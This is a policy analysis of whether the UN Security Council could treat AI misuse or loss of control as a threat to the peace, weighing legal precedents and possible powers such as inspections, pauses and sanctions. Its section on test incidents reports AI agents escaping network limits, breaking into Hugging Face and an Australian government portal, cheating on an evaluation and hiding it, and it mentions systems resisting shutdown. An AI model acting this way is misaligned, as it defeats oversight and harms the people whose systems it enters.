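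Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but its delegate wanted states to decide on the controls nationally. The delegate said any international dialogue should involve governments, include everyone and work by consensus. Russia had taken a similar position on climate change, opposing a larger role for the Security Council. A consensus rule would give every government a veto like the one Russia already has in the Council.

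The meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development, as the Polish broadcaster RMF24 noted in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Of the five permanent members, France and Britain clearly accepted the warning and wanted common rules. The other three did not deny that AI needs controls. But opposition from the United States, which has the leading developers, would be enough to defeat any binding text.

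### Threat language inside states

Governments also use security language about AI at home, where the resulting powers go to the governments themselves. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article ten days before the Security Council met. According to *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, he called for tighter government supervision of AI to protect political stability, resist disinformation by "hostile forces" and compete militarily with countries such as the United States. He cited American models as examples of new cyber threats and warned that foreign intelligence services could use AI for large-scale espionage.

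Chen wanted to protect China's political order, while Fu Cong spoke to the Council about an asset belonging to all humanity. The two statements are compatible, but the first supports giving the security ministry more power and the second supports sharing technology. Jinghan Zeng had described a similar pattern in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), arguing that Beijing presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, scholars and the public. His argument rests on an interpretation of official language from before the present generation of models, and it is a better guide to the purpose of such language than to its effects.

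In the United States, the security argument has mostly supported fewer restraints on developers. Trump told the General Assembly, "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins", and presented AI as a race with China that his country was winning. *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a Truthdig opinion article, argues that if American technological primacy is a national-security imperative, the administration can call any slowing of American development strategically dangerous. In this argument, the danger is a rival's success. On 14 September Trump had dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI threatens humanity, but he also promised the General Assembly that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

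The same person can make both arguments. Amodei asked the Council for agreements between all states, and he had also urged Washington to restrict sales of powerful AI chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied to such calls that "threat narratives" and hostile competition make it harder for countries to govern AI together. Amodei's two requests are compatible, because a government can try to stay ahead of a rival while negotiating with it. But the Chinese government may see a warning about loss of control as another reason to hold China back.

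Britain has used the language of security threats to support both international rules and the work of its own security services. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then the foreign secretary, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to lead an effort on global standards. In the same speech he told his security chiefs to begin work on a National Centre for Information Defence, which would detect and disrupt hostile disinformation. Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* adds that British officials expected companies to give them "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. Britain could set up the centre without the agreement of other countries, which the global standards would require.

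On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree, as a core principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarises the appeal. Like most of the requests made in New York, his appeal was for an agreed principle, not an institution with powers.

The European Union has relied more on the language of risk. Its AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by how much harm they might do, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it through the ordinary legislative procedure after years of argument. The Act does not cover AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so national governments kept control of the area where security language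 is strongest.

These examples are mostly speeches and plans, and they do not establish how much power any government has gained. They do show why calling AI a security threat may not help an international body. A minister who persuades her own public that AI is a threat can ask her own parliament for money, staff and legal powers. To get the Security Council to act, she has to persuade foreign governments to accept limits on themselves, and some of them may regard her country's AI as the threat.

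### The US-China channel and the White House accord

Two days after the Council's meeting, the United States announced a direct channel with China for AI incidents. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments had discussed a notification system for incidents that rise to a national security level, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the countries would also hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

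The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A government that can quickly ask whether an attack came from a runaway system or a hostile order is less likely to retaliate by mistake. The channel also partly meets all four briefers' request for better incident reporting. But it connects only two governments and excludes the UN. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database. Australia would learn nothing from the channel unless one of the two governments chose to share information.

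The channel is also hard to reconcile with the view that AI warnings are a hoax. By agreeing to it, the American government accepted that some AI incidents could endanger national security and that it might need to discuss them with China, its main rival. But the agreement left every decision to the two governments.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the arrangement as self-policing. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

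An outside auditor could be a real check if it has full access and can publish its findings, but the accord did not change the companies' legal position. It brought in most of the leading American developers in a single day, which no treaty or resolution could have done, and it did so by asking only for what they were willing to give. It covers no Chinese developers.

### Why the Council has not gone further

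The UN Security Council has not accepted any exceptional measure on AI. It has not determined that AI is a threat to the peace, though it made that finding about Ebola. Members did not vote on a text about AI at any of the Council's four meetings on AI from 2023 to 2026, though they voted on one about climate change in 2021.

Most members might accept a vote even though none has been held. Since 2025 the United States has said that it will not accept international control, so a sponsor would spend months negotiating a text that the United States would almost certainly block. France and Britain may have judged that a public defeat would do more harm than proposing no draft, since a failed securitising move also weakens the speaker's authority.

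The speakers may also want less than their language suggests. A threat to all humanity would seem to justify inspections or limits on what companies may build, but the speakers asked mainly for standards, tests and incident reports. They may have chosen requests that governments could accept, or they may think these measures would be enough. Even if the Council had granted every request, it would have gained little new authority over developers.

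The General Assembly's 128 speeches are better evidence that states are paying attention to AI than that they accept it as a security threat. Many speakers were concerned with fair access to the technology, and a government that fears exclusion from AI wants more of it. The states that do accept the danger disagree about who should hold the authority to address it. In Kreuder-Sonnen's account, an international body's emergency powers require at least the tacit consent of its most powerful members. The United States has so far accepted cooperation with China and promises from its own companies, but has refused that consent to any international body.

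## Whether AI misuse or loss of control could count as a threat to the peace

The judges in the Tadić case recognised that the Security Council has wide discretion, so it could find that AI is a threat to the peace if it had the votes. That finding could still be unreasonable or inconsistent with the Council's past practice. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists clarifying how AI relates to Article 39 among the things the Council could do with its existing tools.

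A case for the finding rests on four premises:

1. A threat to the peace need not involve an armed attack.
2. Harm from AI can cross borders.
3. No single state can contain it.
4. The evidence is strong enough to act on.

### How well the premises hold

A threat to the peace need not be an armed attack, and this is the most legally secure of these points. Article 39 lists threats to the peace separately from breaches of the peace and acts of aggression, so a threat must include something short of an attack. In January 1992 the Council's members declared that instability with economic, social, humanitarian or ecological causes had become a threat to peace and security. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak was a threat, although there was no attacker.

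However, a finding still has to show a connection to peace. The Ebola resolution warned of unrest in countries that had recently been at war, and China, which abstained on the climate draft, said it was unclear how climate change affected peace. An AI system that ruins a company, or even kills people, does not necessarily bring any two governments closer to war, so supporters of a finding need to explain how AI could lead to violence. One possibility is that a government finds an intruder in its power grid, cannot tell whether a rival ordered the attack or a company's test went wrong, and retaliates by mistake. The United States and China took this risk seriously enough to agree on a channel for AI incidents, but no such retaliation has happened yet. When Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its systems, its prime minister criticised the company for telling him late.

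Harm from AI can cross borders, but so can many harms that the Security Council ignores, such as ordinary online fraud. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the China-based World Internet Conference, argues that no country can effectively constrain AI alone or escape its effects. It reports about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from a monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the increase probably reflects greater press interest. Most of the incidents involved issues such as privacy, transparency and digital security, and few would concern a body responsible for preventing wars.

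*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building checks into computer chips, suggests a narrower focus because states disagree about bias and misinformation, which are not clearly matters of international security, but agree more about wanting to avoid losing control of a powerful general-purpose system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that more than twenty countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of both misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, at Britain's AI summit in 2023. A finding that one of these dangers threatens the peace would be easier to defend than a finding about AI in general. The Security Council took a similarly narrow approach in 2014, when it named one Ebola outbreak rather than disease in general.

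The premise that no single state can contain the danger is more doubtful. Two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web (2026). Frontier developers are also much easier to find than terrorist cells, because they have offices, employees and heavy electricity use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research point to a California statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which address loss of control. If the two leading countries could prevent most of the harm by regulating their own companies, the obstacle is their willingness to do so.

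But states that host no frontier developers have no such option. Australia cannot inspect a test in California, and no government can recall a model once people everywhere have downloaded it. Article 39 also does not require the state in control to be unable to act. The Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban because they could have handed over Osama bin Laden and refused. The premise is therefore better stated as "the affected states cannot protect themselves". That is true, but the finding then becomes a criticism of the state that could act and does not, which for AI may well be a permanent member.

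The Charter sets no standard of proof, so in practice the evidence has to persuade the members who vote on it. When the Council acted on Ebola in 2014, it had a count of cases that was doubling every few weeks. When it acted on the risk of nuclear terrorism in 2004, it had a few alarming examples, but no terrorist group had a nuclear weapon. Over Iraq in 2003, members heard confident claims that turned out to be false, and most declined to act on them. The evidence for some AI dangers is considerably better than for others.

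### A group uses a model in an attempt to make a biological agent

If an armed group consulted a commercial AI model while trying to make a biological agent, the Security Council could respond under its existing doctrine. It has already called any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace, in Resolution 1373, and said the same of the spread of biological weapons, in Resolution 1540. States must already outlaw such an attempt, as well as any help or finance for it, and the group's members would be equally guilty whether they had used an AI model or a textbook.

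Governments that resist the expansion of the Council's role also recognise this danger. India criticised the Council's lawmaking in 2004 and voted against the climate draft in 2021. But at a debate on technology and conflict that Latvia convened on 24 November 2026, its ambassador called the possible misuse of new technologies by terrorists and non-State actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Dario Amodei also thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was the agreement every state could support.

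The existing findings cover the company that made the model much less clearly than they cover the user. Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit assistance, but criminal law usually treats someone as an accomplice only if they knew what their help was for, and a developer with millions of customers seldom knows. A prosecutor might have a case if the developer's staff had read the group's messages and done nothing, but probably not if the model had simply answered a disguised question. A new finding about AI would matter mainly if the Council wanted to place duties on developers before anyone misused their products.

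Treating AI misuse as a threat to the peace because it could aid biological attacks would require evidence that AI makes such attacks more likely to succeed, and the best experiment so far is inconclusive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

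The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large advantage). The trial counts against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit. It also does not measure the effect of AI on trained biologists, who could make better use of advice, or the abilities of the stronger models released since then.

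Developers have been more cautious than this result might seem to warrant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts under Yoshua Bengio, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That uncertainty partly reflects the limits of the tests. Still, safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers, so companies have some reason not to add them needlessly.

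This uncertainty about how much AI helps matters less for a finding under Article 39 than for the more ambitious step of regulating developers. In 2004 the Council acted because some groups wanted these weapons and the consequences could be terrible, without asking whether terrorists were likely to succeed. A group caught trying to acquire them would be better evidence of both than most of what delegates heard then, however much or little its AI model had helped.

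### A developer's agents enter foreign systems during a test

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, examines the 2026 attack on Hugging Face in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past limits on their network access. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

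About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period investigators examined, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI later said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

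The Australian incident was smaller, but it involved a government. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a health department portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Asharq Al-Awsat dates the access to 18 July, although other accounts say 18 June. The portal held aggregated figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI informed the government on 10 September. Officials closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

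Other organisations besides OpenAI have had this problem. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, describes a cyber evaluation run by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, until a human maintainer refused it. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, and found no real-world harm. In October Anthropic reported unintended actions by its own models, some during ordinary use, and said these too had minimal effects.

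Whether these incidents were losses of control depends partly on the definition. The agents acted against the intentions of the people responsible. OpenAI failed to notice for days, but it could stop the agents once it knew. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure, and that such significant losses of control were already happening. The article in Eurasia Review ranks the incidents low on a scale that ends with a system nobody can ever bring back under control. Both descriptions are defensible. Only the top of that scale resembles the danger to humanity that speakers described to the Security Council.

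The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, first gives a mundane explanation, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more concerned about training, which it thinks can leave agents with aims that nobody gave them and a tendency to break safety rules deliberately and hide it. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but warns against taking that as reassurance. It raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a question of collective security, no longer one for companies alone to manage. This falls short of a legal argument, since the panel does not prescribe policy and its mandate excludes military uses.

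Other readers put more weight on the company's negligence. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. If so, courts and regulators seem better suited to the problem than the Security Council. But the essay also says that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs investment. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had criticised the panel's earlier report for presenting AI in a way that hides the people who build and deploy it. His complaint also matters legally, because a resolution that named AI itself as the threat would not specify who had to address it.

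Under Article 39, the Council can find a threat to the peace without showing that anyone intended harm or broke the law, as it did in 2014 over the Ebola outbreak. Intent does matter to how the Council responds. In the cases discussed here, its binding orders dealt with people or governments it considered wrongdoers, while it responded to Ebola with requests. Existing law also treats AI misuse and loss of control differently.

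| | Misuse for a biological weapon | Loss of control during a test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | People who intend it | A system acting against its developer's wishes |
| Existing finding by the Council | Yes, in 2001 and 2004 | None |
| Duty already on states | Outlaw the attempt and any assistance | A general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states |
| What a court usually looks for | Intent or knowledge | Carelessness, unless a statute makes the company liable without it |
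| Where the source is likely to be | Anywhere | Often in a permanent member of the Council |

The general duty in the table comes from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships. The duty applies only if the state knew of the danger. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does on its own, so Australia would have to show that American officials knew about the danger and let it continue. Britain's position would be harder to defend if an agent from its own institute's evaluation had done damage abroad, because a government body was running the test.

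The incidents were not serious enough to justify finding a threat to the peace. The Australian data were statistics, and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the largest attack was mostly between two American companies. Complaints, lawsuits and better national rules could deal with harm on this scale, though some of the rules have gaps. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the attack probably falls outside the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The European Union could close that gap without the Security Council.

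A worse accident could change the answer. If agents from a test disabled hospitals in several countries and their developer could not stop them, the case for finding a threat to the peace would be at least as good as it was for Ebola. The United States could still veto an order concerning an American developer, because a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI but not from votes on measures under Chapter VII. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, adds that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to the direct participation of companies, and often firmly opposed to it. The Council can invite a chief executive to speak, as it did in September 2026, but he has no seat there and does not have to answer its questions.

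### Experts judge that a planned system is likely to escape control

Suppose a group of respected scientists concludes that a system a developer plans to train would probably escape human control. The system does not exist yet, nobody has been harmed, and the developer and its government reject the assessment. This is the hardest case for the Council, although the possible harm is the greatest.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, tries to settle the question in advance by having its parties recognise that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would threaten global security and everyone's life. Parties could then take "protective actions" to prevent its development, including an appeal to the Security Council. An executive council would review each action, which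 would have to end once the states involved had verified that the threat was gone. The draft cannot settle the question for states that do not join, and disputes would be most likely with them.

The commentary cites Chapter VII and the Council's sanctions on Iran as precedents. Iran is a useful comparison because the Council acted on a risk. In December 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and restricted its nuclear trade, without claiming that Iran had a bomb. The resolution cited proliferation risks and did not expressly find a threat to the peace. But Iran had no veto, and the IAEA had inspected it for years and found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Physicists also know how much enriched uranium a bomb requires. By contrast, a developer that plans a large training run has usually broken no international rule, no international agency inspects it, and scientists have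 no comparable measure of how close a system is to escaping control.

No official scientific body has yet made the judgement that this case assumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the summer's incidents, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a severe loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its first report that safeguards could not keep pace with capabilities. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the report also found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The panel's September brief did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen. The claim that nobody can guarantee control is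 much weaker than the claim that a particular system will probably escape it.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI development now. They start from the widely shared view that the probability of human extinction from AI is unknown but not zero. They then apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle is best known from environmental law, but they regard it as a general principle of international law. They base the obligation on this principle combined with the right to life in human rights treaties.

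Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Even if their argument succeeds, it places a duty on each state to regulate its own developers and gives the Security Council no new power over a state that fails to do so. A probability above zero is also a very low threshold that many speculative dangers would meet. Their point about irreversible harm is more persuasive. The Council could still do some good after Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people, but if an AI system could permanently escape human control, it might be too late to act once the first people had been harmed.

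Governments might avoid relying on a forecast by agreeing on warning signs beforehand. On 21 September 2026, at the initiative of Finland and Norway, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. The UN Secretary-General drew attention to a proposal for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". With a threshold, governments could test for a specific capability, such as whether a model can copy itself to outside computers without help, instead of judging a prediction about a system nobody has built. Calling a meeting would not require a finding under Article 39. Governments would still have to agree on thresholds that reflect the danger, and the developer or its government would have to let somebody check.

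### What would stop the next forecast

If the Council accepted a forecast about AI, governments could bring it others, about gene editing, artificial cooling of the climate, or mass migration. Mexico worried about such a precedent in 2004, and Russia made a similar argument against the climate draft in 2021. Forecasts are also easy to abuse. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry could find experts to call the rival's next model uncontrollable, and outsiders would have trouble checking the claim without access to the model. Even in Iraq, where inspectors could visit the sites, they needed weeks to refute parts of the case for war.

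The Council has acted on forecasts before, however. Resolution 1540 was largely a response to attacks that had not happened, yet the Council has not since declared every imaginable danger a threat to the peace. Its members' interests have restrained it more than any rule about evidence. This offers little reassurance to states without a veto, because only permanent members can block an unwelcome forecast about their own companies.

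Anyone who argues that expert forecasts justify finding that AI threatens the peace must explain why they did not justify the same finding about climate change. Climate scientists agree far more about warming than computer scientists do about loss of control, and much of the damage from warming will last for centuries. One possible answer is that an AI forecast would concern one planned system, which a single decision could halt, whereas emissions come from billions of decisions. The Security Council is better at ordering someone to stop an activity than at managing an economy. A rule limited to irreversible harm from a specific act that someone can still stop would exclude most forecasts that governments might bring to the Council. It would also cover a few dangers unrelated to AI, such as a reckless experiment with a contagious virus, but those probably should count as threats to the peace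 too.

The wording of a finding would matter as much as the evidence for it. At the November debate, the Secretary-General named three main risks from AI to international peace, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*: its growing military use, disinformation, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. The list did not separately include the escape of a civilian system from human control. If the Council found simply that "AI" was a threat to the peace, a government could cite the finding to justify jailing people for satirical videos, much as governments can use the undefined word "terrorism" in Resolution 1373 against dissidents.

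## What authority over states and developers the precedents would support

The earlier cases led to very different powers, so a finding that AI threatens the peace, however carefully worded, would not determine which powers an international body should have.

| Case | Trigger | Who had to obey | Instrument | Time limit | Review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism laws, 2001 | The attacks of 11 September | Every state | Chapter VII resolution | None | Reports to a committee of Council members | The Council kept the power |
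| Laws on weapons of mass destruction, 2004 | Fear that terrorists would obtain them | Every state | Chapter VII resolution | None for the duties | Reports to a committee of Council members | The Council kept the power |
| List of named suspects, from 1999 | Embassy bombings, then 11 September | Every state, by freezing the suspects' assets | Chapter VII resolutions and a committee | None | None at first, later an Ombudsperson | The Council kept the list but accepted a fairer procedure |
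| Inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003 | The invasion of Kuwait | Iraq | Ceasefire resolution under Chapter VII | None | Inspectors' reports to the Council | Iraq disarmed, but two permanent members invaded it |
| WHO emergencies, from 2003 | SARS | States must report outbreaks but may ignore advice | Regulations that states can reject | Three months for recommendations, renewable | An advisory committee, later inquiries | Permanent powers since 2005, with more openness after swine flu |
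| Ebola, 2014 | A fast-growing epidemic | Nobody | Council resolution making requests | None, but limited to one outbreak | None from outside | Aid arrived, but nearly a third of states restricted travel |
| Climate draft, 2021 | Effects of warming on conflicts | UN staff | Draft Council resolution | Two years for a report | None | Vetoed |

No international body in these cases gave a company an order that bound it directly. The effects reached companies through national law, government contracts or lost customers. The Security Council also never imposed a burden that a permanent member was determined to prevent, since any of the five could have vetoed it.

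The cases differ most in how many states they covered and how intrusive they were. The Council told every state to write laws but hardly checked whether governments applied them, while inspectors with access to any site went to only one country, which had just lost a war. The WHO's recommendations, which states may ignore, lapse unless renewed, but the Council's binding duties have no end date. An AI measure based on these cases would probably be either broad and weakly enforced, or strict and aimed at a state without powerful allies.

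### Five possible powers

The powers in this table run roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Power | Legal basis | Who must obey | Closest precedent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to pass national law | Chapter VII resolution or a treaty | All UN members, or the treaty's parties | Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | Disagreement about what the laws should contain |
| Incident reporting to an expert committee | The same, if reporting is to be compulsory | States, which then bind companies | Reports of outbreaks to the WHO | Commercial and military secrecy |
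| Inspection of developers and data centres | A treaty, or Chapter VII without the state's consent | The host state | Chemical plants by consent, Iraq under pressure | The host state's refusal |
| Temporary recommendations or orders to pause | Article 39 for recommendations, Articles 40 and 41 for orders | Nobody, or the host state | WHO recommendations, and the order to Iran to stop enriching uranium | No agreed test for when to stop or restart |
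| Sanctions on a named developer | Article 41 | Every state | Sanctions on al-Qaida suspects and Iranian companies | The veto, and harm to customers |

### Laws and incident reports

The Security Council could reach developers by requiring states to pass national laws, much as Resolution 1540 reaches exporters. It might require every state to license the training of models above a certain size. A national regulator would examine the developer's safety tests, and a company that trained such a model without a licence would risk a fine.

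States would find it harder to agree on the content of such laws than they did for nuclear or chemical weapons. On 24 November 2026, António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because someone held the makers to account. National agencies do most of that work in all three fields, often to shared international standards, so his comparison supports a duty on states more than a world regulator.

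This power is also the closest to what the United States says it wants. Its delegate, Michael Kratsios, advised other governments in September to regulate for their own people, and a resolution like 1540 leaves the details to national legislatures. But he said dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He would presumably object to the Council telling Congress to pass a law, even if Congress could choose most of the wording.

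The health regulations are a better model for incident reports than the 1540 Committee. Governments send that committee descriptions of their laws, whereas they must tell the WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Only five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty that requires them to warn other countries of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders.

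An AI version would need national law to give a developer perhaps a day to tell its regulator that one of its agents had entered somebody else's system, and the government would then pass the report to the committee. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into the country's health portal at least seven weeks after it happened. A deadline that starts at discovery would help only if the developer monitored its agents closely enough to discover intrusions.

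Governments might still withhold reports. China hid SARS partly because the news would hurt trade, and a government proud of its AI industry has a similar motive. A report could also reveal a weakness that other attackers might use. The committee could therefore also accept information from victims, as the WHO uses unofficial sources.

The Council already has the beginnings of such a body. Latvia and Greece set up an informal expert group on technology and security, which was due to hold its first meeting in November 2026. Sada El-Balad reports that eight other Council members joined them. The group is meant to study the effects of new technology and share expertise, but it cannot require anyone to report anything. Turning it into a committee with a right to information would take a new decision by the whole Council.

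### Inspections

The chemical industry is a better precedent than Iraq for inspecting private companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states, and it has inspected thousands of commercial plants. Each member passes a law that lets the inspectors in. American law allows officials to get a warrant if a company refuses entry, but it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. American firms have accepted foreign inspectors under these rules.

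OPCW members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site where they suspect cheating. None did so in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a government that accuses another risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and risks being accused in return. A similar right for AI might deter some cheating, but an agency could not rely on governments to use it.

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, compare electricity use with the work the developer had declared, read training logs and test the finished model. They would find it harder to show that nobody had copied the model to an undeclared site. Developers would also worry about theft, because a frontier model is a set of files that someone could carry away. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because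 it might expose proprietary information.

Many proposals for AI inspection use the IAEA as a model. It can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, which gives the states with the most to lose a reason to take part. The agency missed Iran's secret nuclear sites until an Iranian opposition group exposed them in 2002, and its inspectors then followed up. An AI agency would also need whistleblowers or intelligence to tell it where to look.

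The United States and China could also inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. The first treaty allowed short-notice visits and permanent monitoring at certain factories, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. This worked for years even though the two countries trusted each other very little. But Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the latest treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan could end AI inspections just as quickly, perhaps when both countries most needed them.

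### Pauses and sanctions

An international body could recommend a pause without new powers to compel compliance. The Security Council can make recommendations under Article 39, and an agency modelled on the WHO could issue them for three months at a time. A developer could ignore the advice, but its insurers, customers and the companies that rent it computing power might act on it. The WHO's advice affected travel to Toronto in much the same way during the 2003 SARS outbreak.

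The nearest precedent for a binding order to pause is the Security Council's order to Iran. In July 2006 the Council gave Iran a month to suspend uranium enrichment, relying on Article 40, which covers provisional measures. Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41. An order to pause AI development would likewise go to the developer's government, which would need a law allowing it to stop a training run.

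The harder problem is deciding when a pause may end, because scientists have no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping control. If lifting the order required a vote, any permanent member could use its veto to keep a rival state's developer idle. The United States could block the lifting of the oil embargo on Iraq in the same way. A pause that lapsed automatically would avoid this, but it might end before anyone had made the system safer. Stopping one company could also let its competitors catch up, so an order would make more sense if it covered every developer at the same level.

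Sanctions on a named developer would bar everyone else from dealing with it. The al-Qaida list shows that this can put a company out of business, but it is a poor legal model because listing requires a link to terrorists, which a careless developer does not have. The December 2006 resolution on Iran is a closer model because it froze the assets of named companies involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on the basis of the technology they were building.

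Freezing a frontier developer's assets would hurt many innocent people. For example, a hospital that ran its appointment system on the company's model could no longer legally pay for it. The Council could instead impose a narrower embargo that bans selling the developer advanced chips or renting it computing power for training. That would slow its next model without affecting current customers. Neither measure would affect copies of a model that other people had already made.

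### Resolution 1540 rewritten for AI misuse

Resolution 1540 is the most obvious text to adapt because it deals with private groups. The right-hand column shows how its three core paragraphs might read if they covered AI misuse.

| Paragraph | Resolution 1540, in short | A version for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States shall not support non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons. | States shall not support non-State actors that try to use an AI system to make a weapon of mass destruction or to carry out a cyber attack that endangers life. |
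| 2 | States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws against these activities, and against attempts, help and finance. | States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws against such use, against attempts, help and finance, and against supplying an AI system designed for it. |
| 3 | States shall control the weapons and related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls. | States shall control listed AI models, and the chips and data centres used to build them, through testing before release, protection against theft, checks on customers who seek dangerous capabilities, and controls on transfer. |

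The term "non-State actor" can be applied to AI with little difficulty. It would still cover terrorist cells and companies that break the law, but not governments. A state's own hackers could therefore go on using AI as they do now, which would make the text easier for the permanent members to accept but harder to defend to everyone else.

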